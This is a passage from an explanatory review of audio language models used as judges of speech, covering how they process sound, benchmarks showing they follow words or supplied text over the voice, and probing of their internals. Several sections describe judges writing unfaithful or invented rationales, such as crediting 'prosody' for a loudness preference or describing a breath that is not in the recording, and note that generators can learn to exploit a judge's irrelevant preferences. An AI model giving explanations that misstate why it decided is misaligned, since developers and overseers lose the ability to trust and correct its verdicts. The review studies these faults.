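# Whether audio language models explain their judgments faithfully: text bias and invented reasons

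## How a model hears a recording, judges it and explains itself

An audio language model is a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text. It can transcribe speech, name an instrument or answer a question about a noise in the street. Developers now also use them to judge recordings. They play the model a synthetic voice and ask how natural it sounds, or play it two spoken replies and ask which one suits the caller's mood. A model used this way, called an audio judge, returns a verdict (a score, a preference or a label) and often a rationale, a short explanation of the verdict.

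The rationale is much of the appeal, because a developer can't tell what to fix from a score of 3.2 alone. But a language model can write a fluent sentence about intonation even if intonation didn't affect its score. The score may have come from the speaker's words, a transcript in the prompt, or the loudness of the clip. Following one recording through a model makes it easier to see how this can happen.

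### From waveform to answer

Audio Flamingo Next, an open model from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, is a good example because *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for every stage. Given ten seconds of speech, the software resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second on a single channel, which produces 160,000 numbers. It then computes a log-mel spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy of the sound, on a logarithmic scale, in each of 128 frequency bands. Each column covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so the recording fills about a thousand columns.

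The audio encoder, a neural network, then turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, each a list of 1,280 numbers describing a short stretch of sound. This encoder is a further-trained version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. It produces 50 vectors per second of audio, and a pooling step halves that to 25. Ten seconds of speech therefore become 250 vectors, one for every 40 milliseconds.

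The language model cannot use these vectors directly because it works with embeddings, the vectors that stand for pieces of text. A small two-layer network called a projector (Ghosh and colleagues call theirs an adaptor) maps each sound vector into the space of the text embeddings. The 250 resulting vectors then enter the same sequence as the written instruction, and the language model, in this case Qwen-2.5-7B, writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the sound, the instruction, and whatever the model has written so far.

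Because of that dependence, a rationale written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. If the model reasons first, in what researchers call a chain of thought, the verdict can depend on the reasoning. It doesn't have to, because the sound and the instruction are still in the sequence and the model can reach its verdict directly from them.

Other models differ more in their components than in their overall design. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, describe the same three components and a basic choice between continuous vectors, like those above, and discrete audio tokens, which divide sound into units and can lose acoustic detail through compression. The encoder in *SALMONN-2* (2026) learned from audio by self-supervision, without transcripts as targets, and its adaptor reduces the output from 50 vectors a second to 10. The design in *LLM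 can Read Spectrogram* (2026) has no pretrained encoder, and the language model interprets spectral features itself.

Whisper is still the usual choice of audio encoder, but its training may make it less suited to judging voices. A speech recogniser is trained to produce the same words whoever is speaking and whatever their mood, so it may learn to ignore the differences in voice that a judge needs to hear. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern, although its own experiments mostly point to a later stage of the model as the source of the problem.

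### What a transcript keeps and what it drops

The words spoken in a recording are its lexical content, and a transcript preserves them. Everything else is acoustic evidence, such as pitch, loudness, pace, voice quality and background sounds like a dog barking. Paralinguistic cues are the acoustic evidence in the voice itself about how someone is speaking or who is speaking.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) presents VoxParity, a benchmark for voice agents built from 183 telephone and radio scenarios. In nearly all of them, the words stay the same while a change in the sound changes the right action. In one, a caller offers a debt collector forty dollars and says it is all they have until Friday. The agent should process the payment if the caller speaks in an ordinary voice, but send the case to hardship review if the caller is sobbing. In another, a customer agrees to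 have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background.

Mangla also checked how much of this gets into a transcript by Whisper (the large-v3-turbo version). A second voice on the line left a trace in the text in one of 36 cases, and a background event did in two of 13. In 150 calls where the cue lay in the delivery, the hesitations or the speaker, none of the added fillers or repetitions came through. Noise over a word, however, affected the text in all seven cases, because the recogniser got different words. Whisper tidying up its output is not the only cause of the loss. When Mangla used a transcript that kept the fillers and repetitions, the text model gained nothing measurable over the bare script, and adding tags for emotion and background events brought only a small gain (0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1).

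An audio language model receives the sound as well as the words, so in principle it can do better than a reader of transcripts. A model with text bias fails to do so because it gives text more weight than the question warrants and acoustic evidence too little. The text may be lexical content, which is the words spoken in the recording, or supplied text, which accompanies the recording as a transcript, a description, a suggested label, or the sentence that a speech synthesiser was supposed to read. The distinction matters because an evaluator can delete a transcript from the prompt but not the words from the speech. Supplied text can also be wrong about the recording.

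Even correct supplied text has mixed effects. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, had GPT-4o-Audio compare pairs of recordings, with and without accurate transcripts. With transcripts, its accuracy at deciding whether two pronunciations of a word matched rose from 46.0% to 63.0%. At deciding which of two speakers talked faster it fell from 46.9% to 39.1%, and at recognising whether two clips had the same speaker it fell from 61.5% to 51.8%, where guessing gives 50%. (Only the gain carries a mark of statistical significance, so some of the fall may be noise.)

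A starker case comes from Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, who tested SpeechJudge-BTRM, a model that scores the naturalness of speech. They gave it recordings of a short sentence and of a longer one with the same meaning. When the prompt named the short sentence as the target text, the longer recording came out ahead at a rate of 0.705. When the prompt named the longer sentence, the rate dropped to 0.262. The recordings were the same throughout. (Oddly, the winner each time was the recording that did not match the target.)

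### What audio judges do, and who trains them

Audio judges stand in for panels of human listeners, which are slow and expensive. They are commonly used to test synthetic speech. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026) describes two benchmarks that do this. InstructTTSEval uses Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview to assess whether a generated voice followed directions about its style, and EmergentTTS-Eval uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare a voice with that of a reference system. Audio judges also assess the spoken replies of voice assistants. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama write in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) that researchers in this area typically assume a judge with access to the audio will reason reliably about the voice.

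Judges also supply rewards for training other models. In *Resonate* (2026) the model in training generates sounds from text descriptions, and an audio language model gets each result with a yes-or-no question: does it contain the events in the description? The reward is the share of probability that falls on "yes",

$$R = \frac{e^{s_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{yes}}} + e^{s_{\text{no}}}}$$

where each *s* is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to that answer. A judge of this sort writes a single token and no rationale. Its mistakes also travel further than a wrong entry on a leaderboard, since a generator that earns reward for some irrelevant property will learn to produce more of it.

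Some judges, such as the one in *Audio Judge*, are general models working from a prompt. Manakul and colleagues distinguish three ways of judging. The model can score one recording at a time (pointwise), compare a recording against a reference, or compare or match two recordings (pairwise). For replies where both the content and the voice count, they ran three prompts and took a majority vote. One prompt told the model to assess only the words, another only tone and expression, and the third only the quality of the speech. The resulting rankings of voice systems correlated with human preferences at up to 0.91.

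That result does not hold for every task. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an older model, five rated examples and asked it to score the naturalness of synthetic conversations. Its scores correlated with human ratings at −0.05, while ratings from two halves of the human panel correlated with each other at 0.53. The model did slightly better, at 0.13, when it read a written description of the pitch, loudness and timing instead of hearing the audio.

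The alternative is to fine-tune a model for judging, as Meta's GSRM does. Shen and colleagues measured the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel in a set of recordings. They then had GPT-4o write reasoning that led from these measurements to scores human listeners had already given, and trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to produce both the reasoning and the scores from the sound. *QualiSpeech*, an earlier dataset that *CoTTAGE* (2026) counts among the first attempts, used justifications written by people. *UniSRM* (2026) trains a judge that reasons over several aspects of a voice before it states a preference. In both GSRM and QualiSpeech, the model learns from explanations that others wrote for ratings it did not give. This may well improve its verdicts, but it doesn't guarantee that its explanations fit them.

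### Two links and three questions

A rationale is plausible if it reads like a good reason. Almost any rationale from a current model does, so this test is of little use. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) draws the usual contrast between a faithful rationale, which shows why the model gave its answer, and an unfaithful one, which may sound just as convincing. A rationale is grounded if its claims about the sound are true of the recording. A grounded rationale can still be unfaithful, since a judge can describe a voice accurately but have scored it for some other reason. A rationale is underspecified if it is too general to identify the cue that changed the verdict. For example, "clear and natural delivery" may be true of a clip but gives a developer nothing to check.

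Papers use the word "faithful" in different ways. Mousavi and colleagues also speak of faithfulness to the input audio, which is close to groundedness, while Huo and colleagues use "rationale faithfulness" for whether the answer follows the stated reasoning, accurate or not. Both usages involve the same two links. The link from the recording to the rationale fails when the rationale describes sound that is not there or leaves out the sound that mattered. The link from the rationale to the verdict fails when the verdict would have been the same whatever the rationale contained. Either link can hold without the other. In tests of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, Mousavi and colleagues found that the answers generally followed the reasoning, but the reasoning was often loosely tied to the sound.

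For any particular cue, three questions sort this out:

1. Is the cue in the recording? Listening or measuring can settle that.
2. Did it affect the verdict? This takes a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ in the cue and in nothing else.
3. Does the rationale name it? Here one reads the text, with a caution from Huo and colleagues that a word like "prosody" can refer to several acoustic properties, and that a cue missing from the text may still be present inside the model.

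In an invented example, a synthetic voice reads "The museum opens at nine on Sundays." An engineer copies the file and makes the copy 6 decibels louder by multiplying every sample by 10^(6/20), or about 1.995. The pitch, pace, pauses and balance between the voice and any background hiss stay the same. In the log-mel spectrogram, this adds the same constant to every cell. The engineer asks a judge which version sounds more natural, then swaps the order and asks again. Both times the judge picks the louder version and writes that it has "more natural prosody".

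The engineer made one clip louder, and this affected the verdict. The clips are otherwise identical, and swapping their order rules out a habit of picking whichever comes first. A careful engineer would repeat the test with more sentences before drawing conclusions about the judge in general. The rationale does not mention loudness. "Prosody" can be stretched to cover it, but most readers will take the word to mean melody and rhythm, which are the same in both clips. The rationale is therefore underspecified on the broad reading and false on the ordinary one. In a real experiment of this form by Huo and colleagues, the judges tended to prefer the louder clip.

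Now suppose the judge writes that the louder version has a soft breath before "nine", and there is no breath in either. The first question gets a no. The second may still get a yes, strange as that sounds. Once the model has written the sentence about the breath, that sentence is part of the sequence from which it computes the verdict. If the engineer deletes the sentence and the preference disappears, the invented breath was doing real work. (Researchers test chains of thought by edits of roughly this kind.)

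Or suppose the judge picks the second clip and gives the rationale "the second clip is louder", which is true and specific. The engineer then brings both clips to the same level, and the judge still picks the second one. The clips did differ in loudness, but the difference did not affect the verdict. The engineer can only discover this from the second run, because everything in the rationale is correct.

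The judge fails the third question most clearly if it prefers the louder version in both orders and writes only "better overall quality", without mentioning the breath, the melody or anything else about the sound that someone could check against the file.

A rationale that passes all three would give loudness as the reason the judge chose the louder version. The verdict would still be bad, because a louder clip is not necessarily more natural, but the engineer would know to match the clips' loudness before the next run.

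## Measuring whether answers follow the words or the sound

In recordings of ordinary speech, the words and the sound usually agree. Someone who says they are furious tends to sound furious, and talk about cooking tends to come with kitchen noises. A model that transcribes the speech and answers from the transcript can therefore score as well on these recordings as one that uses the sound, so a high score doesn't show which method the model used.

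In a conflict test, researchers make the words imply one answer and the sound another, ask the model about the sound, and count how often it gives each answer. For example, a synthetic voice might say "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!" in a miserable tone, and the question is how the speaker sounds. The answer "sad" follows the voice, while "happy" follows the words. An answer like "angry" follows neither, and researchers need to count such answers separately because a model that is bad at recognising emotion will give many of them.

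### When the voice contradicts the words

The puppy sentence is from a set of clips made for this purpose by Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences, of which some name an emotion, some only imply one, and some are neutral. Three speech synthesisers each read every sentence in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, for a total of 1,248 clips. The prompt for all four models (Audio Flamingo 3, DeSTA2, Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN) was to use only tone of voice and ignore the meaning of the words.

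When the sentence named an emotion, the models' answers matched the words 80% to 100% of the time and the voice 25% to 29% of the time. A model that always follows the words will score 25% on the voice, the same as guessing among the four options, because the words and the voice agree in one clip out of four. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 100% for the words and 25% for the voice on the clips from one synthesiser. Over the whole set, Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) was 0.65 between the answers and the emotion in the words, and 0.08 for the emotion in the voice.

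The synthesised clips did convey emotion, though less clearly than their labels suggest. Forty human listeners recognised the intended emotion in 39.4% of the clips they heard from the weakest synthesiser and 62.0% from the best, compared with 70.8% for real recordings. A conventional emotion classifier, which uses only the sound, scored 46% to 53%.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions built from existing collections of emotional speech. The questions fall into four conditions. In the neutral condition, actors say things like "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotional tones. In the matched condition the words and the voice express the same emotion, and in the mismatched condition they conflict, mostly because the speaker is being sarcastic. The fourth condition uses wordless laughs,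 sighs and breaths. For clips with words, the models answer once from the transcript, once from the recording and once from both.

A model with a favourite answer can score some points without using its input at all, so Chen and colleagues compute what those points would be:

$$E[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_i p_i \, q_i$$

Here *p* is the share of the model's answers that are label *i*, and *q* is the share of clips for which that label is correct. If a model answers "neutral" 80% of the time and 10% of the clips are neutral, that habit alone adds 8 percentage points to its expected accuracy.

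In the neutral condition, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B named the right emotion for 34.0% of the recordings, compared with the 10.9% expected from its answering habits alone. When Chen and colleagues added the transcript, its accuracy fell to 19.8%. The transcript only repeated the words in the recording, so the drop looks like text bias in a very pure form. Other models' results varied. Qwen3-Omni-30B fell from 29.3% to 25.3%, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each fell by about one percentage point, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.9% to 41.7%. The questions also changed, from focusing on the voice when models had only the recording to focusing on the words and voice together when they had both inputs. "Neutral" is a more defensible answer to a question about both.

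In the matched condition, where the transcript and recording agreed, having both helped surprisingly little. Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 38.7% from the transcript alone, 42.4% from the recording alone and 43.1% from both.

The mismatched condition should be the most decisive test, but its results are hard to interpret. Given both transcripts and recordings, the models scored between 36.0% and 42.6%, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 39.0%. Adding the recordings did change which emotions Gemini 2.5 Pro chose. From the transcripts alone, it mostly chose happiness, surprise, sadness or neutral, but with the recordings, many of its answers moved to ridicule and frustration. A model that only transcribed the speech would have had little reason to change its answers, so this result is some evidence against the idea that the models ignore the audio. Chen and colleagues interpret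 the results as showing that the models detect the conflict between words and sound but fail to work out which emotion lies behind it.

### "Neutral" as a habit

Accuracy on the wordless clips ranged from 15.7% to 22.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "neutral" for nearly all clips except those expressing surprise. Chen and colleagues attribute this to missing "lexical grounding", meaning that a model defaults to the safest answer when a clip has no words.

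A laugh has no words for a model to overweight, however, so this can't be text bias in the usual sense. It could be a label prior, which is a preference for one answer whatever the input. Bayes' rule shows how the two differ. If the words and the sound are independent once the emotion is fixed, then for each emotion *e*

$$\log P(e \mid \text{words}, \text{sound}) = \log P(e) + \log P(\text{words} \mid e) + \log P(\text{sound} \mid e) + \text{constant}$$

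A model with text bias behaves as if it gave the words too much weight, while a model with a label prior starts with a large *P*(neutral), even when there are no words. Both will answer "neutral" when an angry voice says "It's eleven o'clock", so a neutral answer to a neutral sentence doesn't show which of the two problems a model has.

Adding a transcript to the same recording is a better test, because a fixed prior is present both times. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lost 14 points when the transcript was added, which a fixed prior doesn't explain, though the change in the question might explain some of it. On identical clips of the neutral sentences from Corrêa and colleagues, Audio Flamingo 3 answered "neutral" 77% to 87% of the time and DeSTA2 only 8% to 11%. Neutral words therefore don't force a neutral answer, and models differ a lot in how often they give one. A simple further check would be to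 play each model silence and count how often it still answers "neutral".

### When the supplied text is wrong

The other way to create a conflict is to leave the recording unchanged and pair it with a false description. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *When Audio and Text Disagree*, did this for 3,000 samples in a benchmark called MCR-Bench. The questions are about everyday sounds, the emotion in lines from the television series *Friends*, and non-verbal vocal sounds. GPT-4o wrote a true and a false description for each sample, and the researchers took an irrelevant one from another dataset. In the prompt, they told the model being tested that the description might be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant.

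Without a description, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct answered 87.5% of the questions about everyday sounds correctly. It scored 100% with the true description, 75.5% with the irrelevant one and 1.5% with the false one. Wang and colleagues summarise the damage as a text influence rate, which for false descriptions works out as

$$\text{TIR} = \frac{\text{answers that went from right to wrong}}{\text{answers that were right without the description}}$$

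The paper gives the total number of samples as the denominator, but the reported figures can't have been calculated that way. Qwen2-Audio has a rate of 98.3%, although only 87.5% of its answers were correct at first. Dividing the 86-point fall by 87.5 gives 98.3%. For true descriptions, the rate counts answers that changed from wrong to right, and for irrelevant ones it counts changes in both directions.

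A second measure, the modal robustness score, is a weighted average of the share of its accuracy a model keeps when given a false description (weight 0.8) and the share it keeps when given an irrelevant one (weight 0.2). Qwen2-Audio scores 18.6%, and about 17 of those points come from the irrelevant-description term.

On the emotion questions, Qwen2-Audio fell from 41.8% to zero. Audio Flamingo 2 was the most robust model on everyday sounds, but it still fell from 68.0% to 35.3%. All seven models in the study are now old, and their developers have replaced several of them, so the numbers aren't a reliable guide to current systems.

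It is also unclear how much a model should trust the description. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from the benchmark's own questions and answers, so a false description often contains a wrong answer to the question. The prompt asks the model to use the description "with discretion" but doesn't tell it to trust the recording when the two conflict. A person listening on poor headphones might well trust a confident caption over what they heard. Wang and colleagues show that supplied text has a very large influence on models, but they don't compare this with its influence on a careful reader.

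Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, supplies much of what is missing. The prompt tells the model that the transcript may be wrong and that it should answer from what it hears. Billa took natural recordings in eight languages and changed one element of each transcript, so that "three cats" might become "five cats" or "morning" might become "evening". The model then chooses between the two versions. There are 57,602 of these items, and the measure is the text dominance ratio:

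$$\text{TDR} = \frac{\text{answers that follow the text}}{\text{answers that follow the text} + \text{answers that follow the audio}}$$

The ratio was 16.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.2% for GPT-4o-audio, 48.8% for Ultravox v0.6 and 63.2% for Qwen2-Audio. Part of each ratio must be due to mishearing. With the recording alone, Gemini got 97.2% of the questions right and GPT-4o-audio 92.7%, so mishearing might account for about 3 points of Gemini's ratio and 7 points of GPT-4o-audio's.

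The most useful part of the study is a control in which Billa had Whisper transcribe the recordings, then gave the same two models both the transcript and the altered text, with equivalent notes on which to trust. Excluding items where Whisper got the crucial word wrong, Gemini followed the altered text 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. So both models can follow an instruction to trust one source over another, but they do so much less reliably when the source they should trust is a recording.

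The wording of the prompt also made a big difference. On the English and Japanese items, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a ratio of 19.0% with the standard prompt, 7.9% when told to ignore the transcript completely, and 3.8% when told that someone had deliberately corrupted it. Telling the model to transcribe the recording before answering raised the ratio to 33.0%. A single figure for Gemini's text bias therefore means little without the prompt. The ratio also depends on the language. With the standard prompt, Gemini's ratio was 8.1% in English and 31.8% in Chinese, while Qwen2-Audio's was higher in English than in Chinese.

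The right score on this measure is zero because the prompt specifies which source to trust. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) rebuilds the test with balanced pairs, varies whether the text or the audio comes first, and counts a model as unbiased if it follows each source equally often. The models it covers still leaned strongly towards text.

The conflicts in Billa's study are all about which words someone said. A model could have a ratio of zero and still be unable to recognize tone, since a good transcript of the recording would be enough to answer every question. The study shows supplied text overriding speech, but it doesn't test whether text also overrides pitch or non-speech sounds such as a barking dog.

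### Misleading words and misleading prompts together

*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests both sources of text on the same kinds of question. Its 2,756 clips cover three types of acoustic evidence. The emotion clips come from Corrêa and colleagues. In the background-sound clips, a synthetic voice talks about one place while the noise of another plays behind it. In the speaker-identity clips, the words suggest a speaker of a different age or gender from the voice, as when a boy's voice reads an old woman's lines.

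The test has three levels for each kind of evidence. At Level 1, the words of the recording contradict its sound. At Level 2, the words and the sound agree, but the prompt contains a false statement such as "The speaker sounds cheerful and upbeat in this recording." At Level 3, the words and the prompt point to the same wrong answer. The models give open-ended answers, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, labels each one as correct, as the wrong answer suggested by the text, or as something else.

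The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the sound, for five of the seven models that Xiong and colleagues tested.

| Model | Emotion, Level 1 | Emotion, Level 2 | Emotion, Level 3 | Speaker, Level 1 | Speaker, Level 2 | Speaker, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 71.1 | 47.8 | 32.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 66.4 | 8.2 | 31.9 |
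| SALMONN | 9.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 7.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 37.9 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.4 |

Guessing among four emotions would give about 25%, so most of the emotion scores are far below chance. Ignorance doesn't usually produce that, and following a misleading source does. In a separate run, 99.7% of GPT-4o-Audio's answers on the Level 3 emotion clips were the trap. When the prompt named the correct emotion instead, the model was right 93.6% of the time. It seems to have repeated whatever the prompt told it. (At Level 1, with no statement to repeat, about a third of its answers were neither correct nor the trap, a group that includes vague answers and refusals.)

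In the speaker results, Audio Flamingo 3 and SALMONN did worst when only the prompt was false. They recovered somewhat at Level 3, where the words were misleading too, although that level should be the hardest. This pattern suggests that the exact statement in the prompt matters as much as how many sources are wrong, but Xiong and colleagues don't explain it.

The paper's larger claim is that models hear the sound but don't trust it. It rests on a sensitivity score, the share of clips for which the verdict of DeepSeek-R1 changes between a recording whose words and sound agree and one where they conflict:

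$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[a_i^{\text{match}} \neq a_i^{\text{mismatch}}\right]$$

Sensitivity is often above 60%, but the robustness score, which Xiong and colleagues calculate as the harmonic mean of sensitivity and accuracy, is often below 20%. They call this difference a gap between perception and trust.

The trouble is that *a* is the mark an answer received and not the answer itself. Take a model that is completely deaf to tone and only reads the words. It hears a happy sentence in a happy voice and answers "happy", which DeepSeek-R1 marks as correct. It hears the same sentence in a sad voice and answers "happy" again, and now the mark is "trap". The model said the same thing both times, yet the pair counts as sensitive. A perfect word-follower would score 100%. GPT-4o-Audio's sensitivity on the Level 3 emotion clips was 98.8%, which is about what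 one would expect of a model that took nearly every answer from the text. (Xiong and colleagues do note that the score is only an upper bound on how often the response changes.)

High sensitivity is therefore not evidence that a model detected anything in the audio. The robustness score has the same problem. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and sensitivity, so when sensitivity is high and accuracy is low, it comes out at nearly twice the accuracy. On the Level 1 emotion clips, Gemini 2.5 Flash has an accuracy of 6.1% and a sensitivity of 89.0%, which gives it a robustness score of 11.4%. Accuracy alone is easier to interpret.

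### Does following the words mean not listening?

A conflict test records only the model's answer, so it can't show why a model answers "happy" when cheerful words are spoken in a sad voice. The model may have missed the sadness, detected it but given the words more weight, or processed the question as being about the speaker's feelings rather than their tone.

Words are often good evidence of emotion. In the equation above, a listener who can barely make out the tone should rely more on what the person says, and listeners are roughly in that position with clips from which people recover the intended emotion only 39.4% of the time. Relying on the words is an error if the question is about the voice alone, as it was for Corrêa and colleagues, but it would be odd to call it one if the question were "How does she feel?" *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) avoids some of the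 ambiguity by having models report both the emotion of the voice and the sentiment of the words, so a model can answer "angry" for the first and "positive" for the second.

People can't fully ignore the irrelevant channel either. In *Processing of Emotions in Speech in Forensic Patients With Schizophrenia*, listeners rated the emotion in one channel while trying to disregard the other, and both patients and a comparison group let the other channel in. Taking everyone together, they had more trouble ignoring the tone than ignoring the words, although that difference was clear in the patients and not in the comparison group. In *Neurocognitive Dynamics of Prosodic Salience over Semantics during Explicit and Implicit Processing*, people also responded faster to emotional tone than to emotional words. Human listeners, in other words, tend to err towards the voice. (This isn't universal, and Corrêa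 and colleagues cite work in which the dominant cue varied with the language.)

Human scores on the benchmarks are rarer. Four annotators listened to a sample of the Level 1 clips from Xiong and colleagues and got 51.7% right on emotion, 75.0% on background sound and 100% on the speaker. The best model accuracies at that level were 14.6%, 14.3% and 72.8%. The annotators had multiple-choice questions and the models didn't, which made the task easier for the annotators but probably doesn't fully account for the gaps on emotion and background sound. The emotion labels may also be unreliable, since nearly half of the human votes disagreed with them.

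Another worry is that benchmarks use mismatches that rarely occur in real speech, such as joyful words spoken in a despairing voice. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, looked for milder disagreements already present in three collections of acted and spontaneous speech. They placed the words and the voice of each clip in the same three-dimensional space (how pleasant, aroused and dominant the speaker seems) and converted the distance between the two points into a probability that the clip is incongruent. These probabilities agreed reasonably well with human judgements of mismatch, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

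Jing and Laban ran gpt-audio-1.5 in June 2026 and found that greater incongruence raised the odds of an error in all three collections whenever the model had the audio. So the difficulty isn't limited to contrived clips. However, an error here means any wrong label, not necessarily the one the words suggest. They also found that comparisons with a text-only model can mislead. When they had a different model, GPT-5.2, read the transcripts, the apparent effect of incongruence on text-only errors changed sign in one collection.

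For the newest models, the best evidence is VoxParity, the benchmark of voice-agent calls in which the words stay fixed and the sound changes the right action. Mangla ran 28 systems on it between 15 and 25 September 2026, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Omni and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The test compares every system with itself. It scores the system on the audio and again on an exact transcript, and the difference is what hearing the call was worth. It then subtracts the same difference for a words-only pipeline, in which Whisper transcribes the call and a text model chooses the action:

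$$\text{gain} = (\text{audio} - \text{transcript})_{\text{system}} - (\text{audio} - \text{transcript})_{\text{words-only}}$$

A system passes if its gain is reliably above zero. Of the 23 systems that could take the test, 11 passed, including the highest-scoring system, Gemini 3.7 Flash, but neither of the two OpenAI systems. Text bias persists in current models, but it is no longer accurate to say that audio models in general ignore the sound.

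The 28 systems' mistakes still lean towards the words. When the sound called for a protective step, the systems went ahead with the routine request 41% of the time, and they took a protective step on 12% of ordinary calls. The words-only pipeline had rates of 58% and 15%, and a group of about twenty volunteers had rates of 18% and 21%. Some of this bias is built into the scenarios, since the words always point to the routine request.

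Mangla also asked the systems separately what they could hear. This helps to distinguish cues that a system missed from cues that it recognised but didn't act on, which look the same in the record of its actions. On the call where a customer agrees to a disconnection while a medical monitor beeps, all four leading systems identified the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway. When a breathless caller asked for an inhaler refill, none of the four noticed the breathing. After a correction for guessing, the four systems recognised the cues about as often as the volunteers did (0.77 against 0.79).

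Whether the systems acted on a caller's emotional state depended heavily on the instructions. The leading systems beat the words-only pipeline by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the scenario stated the rule connecting the caller's voice to an action, but had no detectable advantage when the rule was unstated. After recognising panic, gasping or grief, they took the routine action 6% of the time, compared with 52% after recognising confusion, resignation, sarcasm and other quiet states. Some of that may be a defensible judgement about what a sobbing debtor wants, and Mangla concedes that a reader could contest several of the prescribed actions.

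These breakdowns are exploratory, and for 247 of the 309 scored recordings, no person had checked that the cue was audible. A Gemini model had approved those recordings, but it agreed with people only a third of the time on the 61 clips where Mangla could compare them. Subject to these limits, Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the leading systems' scores on calls with a cue by 0.04, while perfect decisions about what they had already heard would raise them by 0.28.

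## Where acoustic evidence loses its influence inside the model

Mangla could separate detecting a cue from acting on it only by asking the systems what they heard, but researchers can look inside an open model. Suppose a model is given cheerful words spoken in a sad voice and answers "happy". The encoder or projector may have failed to pass on the sadness in a form the language model could use, or the language model may have received it but gave more weight to the words. A better encoder might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

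An invented model with one equation shows what each explanation predicts. Let *v* be +1 for a cheerful voice and −1 for a sad one, let *w* be the same for the words, and let

$$s = v + 3w$$

be the logarithm of the odds of "happy" against "sad". Cheerful words in a sad voice give a score of 2, which is an 88% probability of "happy". If we delete the words by setting *w* to zero, the score becomes −1 and the model answers "sad" with 73% probability. That is an overridden cue. If the cue never arrived, *v* is always zero, and deleting the words leaves a score of zero, so the model can only guess.

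If the acoustic cue is lost, the tone should not be recoverable from the model's internal state, and the model should guess when the words are removed. If the cue is overridden, the tone should still be recoverable, and the model should answer correctly once the words are removed. Xiong and colleagues argued from the model's answers alone that the cue is overridden, but their sensitivity score can't distinguish between the two cases.

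### Reading a cue from the activations

The language models that researchers traced in these studies have between 28 and 48 layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the sequence, and these intermediate vectors are called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a cue from them. Researchers freeze the model, play it many recordings with known labels, and save the activations from one layer. They then fit

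$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where *h* is the activation vector, usually averaged over time, and *W* and *b* are the only things they train. The result is the probe's accuracy on recordings it hasn't seen. Repeating this for each layer shows where a cue becomes easier or harder to read.

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested their probes on new speakers and, as a baseline, also ran them on copies of the encoders with random weights. Subtracting the reported gains from the reported accuracies shows that probes on the random copies of the Whisper-style encoders reached at least 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among four emotions. Presumably even an untrained network preserves some simple property like loudness.

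Their recordings keep the words the same, or nearly the same. In IViE, British speakers read sentences such as "He is on the lilo" as a question and as a statement (430 clips). In CREMA-D (4,348 clips) and VESUS (10,073 clips), actors speak the same lines in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio all have Whisper-style encoders. Probes on the output of their projectors identified the emotion 69% to 92% of the time and told questions from statements 71% to 81% of the time, so for these models and cues, the acoustic evidence does reach the language model.

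Phi-4-multimodal, which has a different kind of encoder, gave a different result. Its projector output preserved intonation well enough to distinguish questions from statements 79% of the time, but on VESUS a probe could identify emotion no more than 52% of the time from any encoder layer. The copy with random weights did better, so training seems to have made emotion harder to read, which is the clearest case of a lost cue in these studies.

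### Changing the activations and watching the answer

A probe can show that a cue is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests that by changing the cue inside the model. Researchers run the model on recording A and save its activations, then run it on recording B, which differs in one respect. They run B again, but overwrite one activation with its value from A and let the rest of the network carry on. The patching effect is how far the score moves towards A:

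$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_B}{s_A - s_B}$$

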